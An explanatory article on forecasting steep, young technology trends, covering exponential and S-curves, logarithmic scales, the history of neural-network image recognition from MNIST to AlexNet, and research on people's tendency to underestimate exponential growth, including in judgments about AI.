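# Extrapolating steep, early-stage technology trends: why early AI progress looked unimportant and how forecasters judge which trends will last

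## What are technology curves, and how are they extended into the future?

Technology forecasters estimate what a technology will cost, how well it will work, or how many people will use it at some later date. Some ask experts. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation proposed in the 1950s, polls a panel by questionnaire until its members approach agreement. Other forecasters use trend extrapolation, which means finding the line or curve that best fits past measurements and continuing it past the last one. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolated trends and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The choice is hardest when a trend is steep and young, as several trends in artificial intelligence (AI) have been, because curves that fit the same few early points can later differ by a factor of thousands.

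Forecasters usually start with a performance curve, a graph of a technology's performance over time. Performance may mean cost, speed, accuracy or capability. The measure is often a ratio, such as watts per kilogram for an electric motor or megabits per dollar for magnetic tape, so that a maker cannot improve it just by building something bigger. For long-run trends, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) counts only the record-breaking points across a whole field and ignores the ups and downs of single products or companies. It gives optical photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips, as a case where an apparent flattening in performance did not last.

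### Exponential growth, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, therefore stays the same however large it gets. A quantity that starts at P₀ and has a doubling time T reaches P₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives roughly the doubling time in years, so something that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

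Exponential growth can be fast or very slow. CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, therefore warns against using "exponential" to mean just "fast", as people often do in everyday speech. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) lists improvement rates for eleven technologies. The trends for electric motors and microprocessors are both close to exponential, but only the microprocessor trend is steep. The power of electric motors per kilogram rose by about 2.9% a year between 1881 and 1993, doubling roughly every 24 years, while the number of transistors on a microprocessor rose by about 36% a year, doubling about every two years.

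Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Years elapsed | Quantity | Share of the ten-year level | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 9 | 512 | 50% | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 10 |

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 128 after seven years and 1,024 after ten, so the last three years add seven-eighths of the final total. The growth rate is the same throughout, but someone who watched only the size of the quantity might suppose that something changed around year eight.

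The last column of the table shows that constancy. On an ordinary (linear) scale, neighbouring tick marks differ by the same amount (0, 5, 10, 15). On a logarithmic scale, they differ by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), as MathBench, the University of Maryland's teaching site, explains in *Log transform straightens out exponential growth*. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. CEBM took the logarithm of the cumulative count of confirmed covid-19 cases in the United Kingdom, which rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March. The count curves sharply upward on a linear scale, but its logarithm lies close to a straight line, and CEBM's statisticians used the slope to calculate a doubling time of 2.76 days.

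Forecasters describe the same growth rate in several ways, which readers can mistake for separate trends. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 49% a year. It also gives the same rate as a doubling time of 1.7 years and as a gain of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

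### The S-curve

Something eventually limits exponential growth in the real world. A breeding population runs short of food, an epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a machine reaches the physical limits of its materials. The result is usually some form of S-curve, meaning any curve that rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly, and levels off.

An S-curve starts almost flat, climbs steeply, then levels off at a height called the ceiling. Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow at the inflection point, in the steep middle of the curve. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. On a logarithmic scale, the curve loses its S shape. It begins as a nearly straight line, like an exponential, and flattens as it nears the ceiling.

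An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives examples of physical limits on performance, such as the power of the wind for a sailing ship and the amount of signal a copper wire can carry. The lecture plots performance against engineering effort, whereas most forecasters plot it against time. On a plot against time, a technology may also appear to level off because people stopped working on it. The lecturer recommends the S-curve for raising questions, but adds that it "is not a magic forecasting tool". The curve's shape implies that growth will eventually slow, but not when or at what level of performance.

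### Performance and adoption

Writers on technology often confuse growth in performance, which is how well a technology works, with growth in adoption, which is how many people use it. Adoption nearly always follows an S-curve, as a column in Communications of the ACM notes. Its upper bound is known from the start, since no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, but performance often has no limit that anyone can name in advance.

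Performance and adoption can follow very different timelines. In Woo and Magee's data, electric motors were already improving in 1881. The washing machine, which depends on them, came to market in 1904, reached a tenth of American households around 1929 and did not reach half until the mid-1960s.

Woo and Magee also looked for a link between technological improvement and adoption. They took 18 products sold in the United States, from cars to hospital scanners, and matched each with the improvement record of its core technology. Products built on faster-improving technologies spread faster, especially before they reached 10% of the market. To test whether improvement slows as a product becomes common, they compared the rate of improvement up to 10% adoption with the rate up to 50%. The rate was lower over the longer period for ten products and higher for eight, with no statistically detectable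 difference overall. They concluded that adoption levels off because the market fills up, while the technology keeps improving.

That test is fairly crude, because both periods begin in the same year and so overlap, and the longer one ends at half the market, before most of the levelling-off. Still, it gives reason to doubt anyone who infers from flattening sales that a technology has matured.

The opposite mistake, treating fast adoption as evidence of fast improvement, is more tempting with AI because people have adopted it so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, 10% of the US population used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, every week within two years of its release, and 30% did about six months later. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which draws on national surveys, estimates that 45% of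 Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. These figures measure how many people use AI, and are compatible with models that improve quickly, slowly or hardly at all. Forecasting what the models will be able to do requires a performance curve.

### Neural networks, benchmarks and training compute

Most performance curves for modern AI describe neural networks. A neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units in layers, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers feed the network a large collection of examples, the training set, instead of writing rules for the task by hand. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026),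 the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

Researchers score and compare AI systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. An image recognition benchmark might be several thousand labelled photographs kept out of the training data, and the score is the percentage a system gets right. That score cannot pass 100%, so its curve has to flatten even if the systems keep getting better. Once the leading systems all score near the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, and they call it saturated.

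Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A constant number of points a year is linear growth, which appears as a straight line on an ordinary axis. The same models could show exponential growth on another measure, such as the length of the tasks they can finish.

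Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures how much computation developers use rather than how well the model performs, but researchers can estimate it even for systems that never took the same test. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for more than 100 notable systems dating from 1952 to 2022. The totals range from tens of thousands of operations to nearly 10²⁴. On an ordinary graph, almost all of those seventy years would lie flat along the bottom axis. On a logarithmic scale, they form two roughly straight lines that meet around 2010. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before then, and afterward about every 6 months for all but the very largest systems. Epoch AI puts the doubling time at 5.2 months for the leading language models since 2020.

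### The forecaster's problem

When a steep trend is new, forecasters have few data points, and small differences in how they read them grow into huge differences in the forecast. For example, Sevilla and colleagues report that Amodei and Hernandez, working at OpenAI in 2018 with 15 systems, found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov added seven later systems and estimated a doubling time of more than two years for the period from 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to the assumption of a single trend, where they see a separate group of exceptionally large models. Their own estimate for ordinary systems is 5.7 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold with a doubling time of 3.4 months, about 1,500-fold with 5.7 months, and less than sixfold with two years.

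To fit an exponential, a forecaster takes the logarithm of the data and draws the best straight line through the results. The margin of error around that line widens steadily the further the line extends into the future. But as Cook points out in *Trying to fit exponential data*, the uncertainty widens exponentially once the forecaster converts back to the original units.

A young trend also starts from a low level, which hides the ceiling. If the quantity in the earlier example, which doubles every year, is really on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,024, then at 8 it is less than 1% of the way there, and its growth rate has dropped by less than 1%. Ordinary measurements of a new technology are too imprecise to detect that drop. A technology with a ceiling of a million, or with no ceiling, would look the same at that stage. By the time the slowdown is large enough to measure, much of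 the growth that the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

A line through a few early points can still turn out to be right. In 1965, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, plotted the trend in transistors per chip on a logarithmic scale. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) notes that he had only a handful of data points. The trend, now called Moore's Law, held for decades. But a trend that ended a few years later could have started with the same points.

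## What did observers make of early image recognition?

Image recognition, the task of naming what a picture shows, has one of the longer performance records in AI, starting with handwritten digits around 1990. Researchers recorded their opinions of the results at the time in talks, papers and a written bet. Most expected little of neural networks until autumn 2012, when one network won an international contest by about ten percentage points.

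### Handwritten digits and bank cheques

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to train a network with several layers. Working backwards from the last layer to the first, the algorithm calculates whether strengthening each connection would push the output towards the right answer. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, used backpropagation at Bell Labs to train convolutional networks. These slide small filters across an image, so they can detect the same stroke or edge wherever it appears. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that banks were using LeCun's system to process cheques by the mid-1990s. At one point it read more than a tenth of the cheques Americans deposited.

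The usual benchmark for this work was MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun's best networks of 1998 misread 0.7% to 0.8% of the test digits. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 0.4%.

A rise from 99.2% to 99.6% accuracy looks small. Digits are also among the easiest images to recognize, with ten categories, one object per image and nothing in the background. According to Understanding AI, LeCun and others got poor results when they tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, and some of the researchers moved to other projects.

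### From 9,000 photographs to 14 million

Benchmarks of real photographs were small at first. Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101 as a doctoral student, checking about 9,000 images in 101 categories herself over a few months. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers commonly trained their programs on only 15 to 30 Caltech 101 images per category. CIFAR-10 (2009) had tens of thousands of tiny pictures in ten categories. By 2012 a modest four-layer convolutional network could label 89% of its test images correctly, but nobody could tell from that how the same method would do on full-sized photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

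Li began a much larger dataset, ImageNet, at Princeton in 2007. She had read an estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and wanted a dataset on that scale. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. Her team first planned to pay students to pick and label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in two years by hiring workers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. ImageNet came out in 2009 with 14 million labelled images in nearly 22,000 categories. The main computer vision conference accepted the paper but gave Li a poster session instead of a talk, so she stood beside a printed summary and explained the work to people who stopped by.

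"Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said years later. Other researchers doubted that the algorithms of the time could use so many images.

### The contests of 2010 to 2012

To attract interest, Li's group turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could give five labels for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

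Eleven teams entered in 2010, and the winner's error was 28.2%. In 2011 only four entered, and the best error was 25.8%. Both winners used support vector machines. Programmers chose which features of an image to measure, such as local patterns of edges, and the algorithm then found the boundary between categories that left the widest gap on either side. In her memoir, Li writes that she saw only incremental gains in those two years and began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

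Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% when the team also trained it on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest. Both figures were about ten points lower than the 2011 winner's error. The 2012 runner-up, which used the older kind of method, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

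The organisers changed about a third of the categories in 2011, so earlier and later results are not strictly comparable. But *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also compares AlexNet with other methods on the 2010 test images. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, the best result published since then was 25.7%, and AlexNet's error was 17.0%.

Researchers changed their minds quickly. LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's presentation in Florence and called the result proof. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three contests combined, and most entries used deep convolutional networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), in 2015 the winning error rate fell below the human rate of roughly 5%, and in 2017 it reached 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the contest's classification task.

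### A thousand times larger

AlexNet was a convolutional network that differed little in design from those LeCun had been building for two decades, but it was far bigger.

| | LeCun's digit network (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Parameters (adjustable weights) | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Values per image | 784 | 150,528 | 190 |
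| Categories | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

A thousandfold increase in fourteen years is a doubling about every 17 months, though two points are not enough to tell whether the growth was steady.

LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the 1990s because he lacked the computing power and the training images. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia designed for video games and that carry out hundreds of calculations at once. Training took five to six days and would have taken hundreds of times longer on an ordinary processor.

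Some of AlexNet's ideas were new or recent, and the team measured how much several of them reduced error. Using twice as many filters, spread over two chips, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points. A way of balancing the brightness of neighbouring signals cut it by another 1.2 points, and a change in how the network summarised neighbouring regions cut it by 0.3. Each of these gains was much smaller than AlexNet's lead over the other contestants. Other techniques mattered because they made the network's size possible. With a simpler formula for each unit's output, a small test network learned six times faster. "Dropout", which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, kept the network from merely memorising its training images. So scale was the main change, but researchers could not simply have enlarged the 1998 network and expected it to work.

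An earlier hint of this came in 2010, when a team set a new record on MNIST using backpropagation and distorted copies of the training images, both old techniques. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* argues that this record already suggested that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. Schmidhuber wrote that in 2015, during a dispute over who deserved credit. Few people outside the field would have noticed an MNIST record in 2010.

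### Why most researchers expected little

Researchers who were unimpressed by neural networks in 2005 had seen, or at least heard of, two earlier rounds of high hopes that came to little. Neural networks were popular around 1960, and Olazaran (1993) describes how researchers almost abandoned them later that decade after a controversy over the perceptron, an early single-layer network. Backpropagation revived interest in them in the 1980s, but enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s.

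Simpler methods also did as well as neural networks on the data that people had. The statistician Leo Breiman (1995) called neural networks the current panacea of machine learning. He gave the example of images of healthy and diseased bones, which networks at the Mayo Clinic classified with 95% accuracy and a crude run of CART, a method that builds decision trees, classified with 96%. On MNIST, a support vector machine with some extra training data had an error of 0.6%, against 0.7% for the best of LeCun's 1998 networks. According to Simard and colleagues, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely.

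Hinton conceded in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that support vector machines also had a better theory and gave repeatable results without much expertise. Neural networks had a reputation for black magic. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, wrongly bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large neural networks worked so well on large datasets. Vapnik bet, also wrongly, that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

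Many vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task, and that a program could not learn to recognise objects from labelled examples alone. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that as late as 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

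Understanding AI recounts that its writer took Princeton's introductory AI course in autumn 2008, in the same building where Li's team was assembling ImageNet, and came away from the lecture and the textbook with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that in 2007 people had not thought it appropriate for a conference to have two papers on deep learning, the name for work with many-layered networks. On a July 2010 slide, LeCun (2010) described the machine learning community as one that "oscillates between defeatism and denial".

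Commercial results gave outsiders little reason to reconsider image recognition. Companies used neural networks to read cheques and detect credit card fraud, but these were narrow tasks that gave no indication of how well the networks would handle photographs. Investors showed little interest in the hardware either. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculation. By the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70%, though some of the fall was surely due to the financial crisis. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

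According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the researchers who revived neural networks were, until recently, more likely to call their work machine learning than AI. People who followed news about "AI" might therefore have missed it altogether.

The doubters were mostly right about what they could test. In his 2012 lecture Hinton, who had every motive to defend neural networks, said that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Anyone who tried a deep network on photographs in 1998 got a poor result, which accurately reflected what such networks could do at the time. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet's builders had to work hard to stop it from memorising them. A network of that size would probably have memorised Caltech 101 and failed on new pictures, so it was sensible to design features by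 hand for a dataset like that. LeCun (2006) claimed that convolutional networks already beat shallower methods on handwriting, faces and some other objects, but in the same slides he answered "NO!" to the question of whether anyone had solved the problem of training deep networks.

Some doubters wrongly assumed that a method that failed at one size would fail at every size. A few results already gave reason to question that assumption. Simard and colleagues repeated experiments that LeCun's group had done eight years earlier, using computers about 30 times faster. A plain two-layer network with similar training data now had an error of 1.1% instead of 1.6%. They thought the improvement might be due to the faster hardware or to a change in the formula they used to measure error. They also concluded that the quality of a learned system depends mainly on the size and quality of its training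 set. But the improvement was only half a percentage point, on handwritten digits.

### Who expected more, and why

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had thought since the early 1970s that AI needed more computing power. He was then working on stereoscopic vision, and the university mainframe was far too slow even for that. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his view went against the orthodoxy. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

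In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had seemed to stagnate. Computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). Because budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, researchers used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They went from machines that cost up to a few million dollars in the 1960s and 1970s to $100,000 computers in the early 1980s and then $10,000 workstations, all running at about 1 MIPS. Speeds rose only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

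Moravec compared the rest of AI with computer chess. Chess had prestige, so computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout, and the programs improved from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. If he was right, the flat performance of the rest of AI was weak evidence against its methods, since nobody had tried them with more computing power.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's claim that faster computers drive progress in AI. If they do, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? He also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the bottleneck. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought knowledge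 was the bottleneck, so Moravec's examples could not show that they were mistaken. Moravec replied that most intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computation and knowledge. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power suddenly became abundant.

Moravec's account of the bottleneck fits the later history of image recognition well, but his choice of method does not. In the same exchange, he wrote that forms of learning more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for robots.

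Li was right about data, though her evidence was modest. Her own algorithms had done better when she trained them on Caltech 101, and she expected a larger and more varied dataset to help further. She was not counting on neural networks. When AlexNet's score came in, she writes, most people in her field thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected scientists to use GPUs for things like weather simulation and oil exploration. The people who supplied the data, neural networks and GPUs behind the 2012 result were therefore mostly not working towards it.

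Hinton and LeCun did commit to neural networks, and both said in 2022 that they had never had much doubt. Memories of that kind are unreliable, and these come from people who turned out to be right. Anniversary interviews leave out researchers who were just as stubborn about methods that never worked. Hinton's history also doesn't fully match his recollection, since he and his colleagues tried backpropagation in 1981, found that it did not work very well on their first problem, and dropped it until 1985. But by 2009 he had firmer grounds for confidence. His group used Nvidia's chips to train a network on speech, and the quality of the results surprised him enough that he told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy the same cards.

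The 2012 AlexNet paper stated that all the team's experiments suggested its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This forecast extrapolated from tests in which larger networks and longer training had each helped, and it held up well. By 2015 the error of such networks had fallen by a further factor of three, although this also required new designs from other researchers. A month after that year's ImageNet contest, in 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. Marcus was referring to general intelligence, on which ImageNet scores had no direct bearing.

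### The same scores on two scales

Even after 2012, people could disagree about whether the same scores showed progress speeding up or running out. Sarah Constantin reached both conclusions in 2017. Her first analysis plotted accuracy over time for several AI tasks. She saw that accuracy on ImageNet jumped in 2012 and then levelled off, and suggested that the curve was S-shaped. Progress on MNIST also seemed to be flattening, since the best error rate had taken five years to halve from its 1998 level and about fifteen more to halve again. She concluded that neural networks might be near their limit in image recognition.

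Readers of Constantin's first analysis objected that any accuracy curve flattens as it nears 100%, and she added a correction at the top of the piece. In a second analysis, she plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate instead. On that scale, a system that halves its error rate every year rises in a straight line. She collected results for six image benchmarks, and all except possibly MNIST kept rising, some in a clearly straight line. The ImageNet scores that had seemed to level off also looked straight.

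The contest winners' results show the difference. The third column below gives the yearly gain in percentage points. The fourth gives how many times the error halved per year, which is the yearly rise on a base-2 version of Constantin's scale.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Points gained per year | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
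| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.33 |

In percentage points, the best year was 2012 and the gains mostly shrank from then on. In halvings, the best year was 2015.

The logarithm of the error is the better measure for most purposes, because users notice how often a system fails, and a fall in error from 4% to 2% halves the failures just as a fall from 28% to 14% does. It is less reliable near the end of a benchmark's life. Some photographs show more than one object, and it isn't clear which one the label refers to, so the error may never get close to zero. This could partly explain why the last row of the table shows a slowdown on both scales. MNIST has only 10,000 test digits, so the fall from 0.23% to 0.21% that Constantin recorded for its last few years means just two fewer misclassified digits.

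Constantin saw no sign in the first analysis that neural networks were beating the earlier trends in language tasks, which was a fair reading of the scores she had. She concluded from the second only that more computing power and data should keep improving neural networks on narrow tasks, at least for a while.

A logarithmic plot would not have helped anyone foresee AlexNet. At the end of 2011, a forecaster had two contest results, error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. A straight line through their logarithms implies that the error would halve in about eight years, but it more than halved in the next two.

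## Why is compounding growth easy to miss at its start?

People can miss an exponential trend because they misjudge how it will continue, or because the data they see barely changes. Psychologists have measured this misjudgment since the 1970s. The second problem often comes from how progress is measured, since a test can produce scores near zero for years while the systems that take it improve steadily. A better intuition for exponentials doesn't help someone who has only those scores to go on.

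### Exponential growth bias

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe such errors with a formula. When a quantity grows by a factor of e^b a year (e is about 2.718), people estimate a factor of αe^(βb). If people judged growth accurately, β would be 1. For most people it was about 0.2 when they saw a row of numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The multiplier α varies from person to person but doesn't depend on the growth rate, and it was usually 1 or slightly more. Someone with an α of 1 would continue the pollution index to about 400 from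 the numbers and about 180 from a graph. Longer records don't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, because people underestimate the growth factor and then apply that low estimate consistently.

Some of these low answers may have been sensible, because real pollution could hardly rise 150-fold in five years, and a person who expects growth to slow will guess below the exponential. That reasoning doesn't apply to compound interest, where the bank fixes the rate. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, asked 455 Americans to estimate, without calculating, what a $1 deposit would grow to. For year 40, 79% guessed too low at 10% annual interest, and all of them did at 50%. The correct answer at 50% is about $11 million, while the median guess works out to roughly $135.

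The bias also appears in household finances. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which households estimated the total repayment on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. A total of $1,200 implies a yearly rate of about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, but it is tempting to answer 20%. Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists adjusted for many other differences between them. This correlation can't prove that the bias caused the debt.

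Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, studied the bias during a real epidemic. In the second half of March 2020, they asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates lay almost on a straight line. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Part of the error surely came from ignorance of the news, but it can't have come from a belief that the epidemic would slow down later, because those days had already passed.

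### What reduces the bias

Lammers and colleagues tried two corrections. In one experiment, some participants were first told, in three sentences, that many people wrongly assume a constant pace and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than those of a control group, though still not enough. In another experiment, all participants were given the current case count and the doubling time and asked to forecast the count 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated it at four intermediate points, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who forecast only the final count. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to reduce the bias with instructions, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more receptive here because the threat was personal and constantly in the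 news.

People also estimate growth better when it is stated as a doubling time. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many cases of a disease there would be after 30 days, starting from just under 1,000. Among those told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and the median guess was 15,000, when the true figure was about a million. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate, 67% showed the bias and the median guess was 256,000, so most people still guessed far too low.

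Logarithmic charts can reduce the underestimation of exponential growth, but they can also cause other errors. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, underestimates were worst on linear charts, and forecasts from logarithmic charts were much closer to the correct values. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* and also found less bias on a logarithmic scale. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw a logarithmic chart overestimated future growth on one question and misread the small tick marks as if the scale were linear. People who saw a linear chart underestimated growth on the same question. They described the existing data very accurately but did badly when comparing where two curves were going.

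Expertise reduces the bias without removing it. Ciccione and colleagues found that people with more mathematical knowledge showed less of it. Econlib (2009) describes a study in which people estimated the total growth from 25 years at 5% a year. The correct answer is 238.64%, and about 90% guessed too low, though experts underestimated by less than the others. People also seem unaware of the problem. Participants in the experiment reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated their own accuracy. The paper notes that a pocket calculator fixes arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

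The bias should matter less for forecasters who fit a line to the logarithms of the data, because they don't extrapolate by intuition. It probably matters more for people who never do the calculation, including those who decide whether to commission a forecast.

### Judgments about AI

Hardly anyone has tested whether the bias distorts people's views of AI. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. The median answer for beating a human in an image matching contest was 2020, although by Meikle's account a computer had done it in 2015. The median was also 2020 for beating a professional poker player, which a computer had done earlier in 2017. For each of four tasks that computers had already done, between 5% and 15% of participants answered "never".

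These answers show that people had missed the news, which is different from misjudging a growth rate. Meikle's next study fits the bias less well. Another 388 people predicted when future milestones would arrive, and their dates were no later than those experts had given in earlier surveys. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with the experts' 2045. For an AI that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, their median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

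Meikle and Bryan Bonner published further experiments in 2024. They again attributed low expectations of AI to the bias, and found that people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even after predicting the growth rate themselves. The University of Kansas' announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times. It gives the result as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

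More recent writers tend to assume that the bias applies to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, suggests that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand exponential growth, but doesn't test the idea. People's habit of judging AI as they would judge a person may matter as much. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that this habit leads them to treat failure at an easy task as strong evidence of low ability. That inference works for humans, who can usually do easy things before hard ones, but AI systems fail at some trivial tasks while succeeding at very complex ones. One silly mistake can therefore lead people to dismiss a system that is improving fast.

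### Tests with a floor and a ceiling

Early growth can be hard to see in the available scores, even for someone who judges exponentials perfectly. A percentage score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and near either limit a large change in ability produces only a small change in the score.

Statisticians often describe a success rate by its odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, can be any number. Suppose a system's log-odds start at −5 and rise by 2 every year. Its odds then grow exponentially, multiplying by about 7.4 each year.

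| Year | Log-odds | Score | Points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | – |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 4 |

This system improves at a constant rate, but someone who looked only at its score would think it was useless for a year, made a breakthrough in the third year and had stagnated by the fifth.

Before year 0, progress is even harder to see because scores are so close to the floor. On a test of 100 questions, a system with a true success rate of 0.7% has about an even chance of scoring zero. A year earlier, at log-odds of −7, its success rate would have been 0.1% and it would have scored zero nine times out of ten. Its developers would most likely see no more than one right answer in either year. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the average score from guessing.

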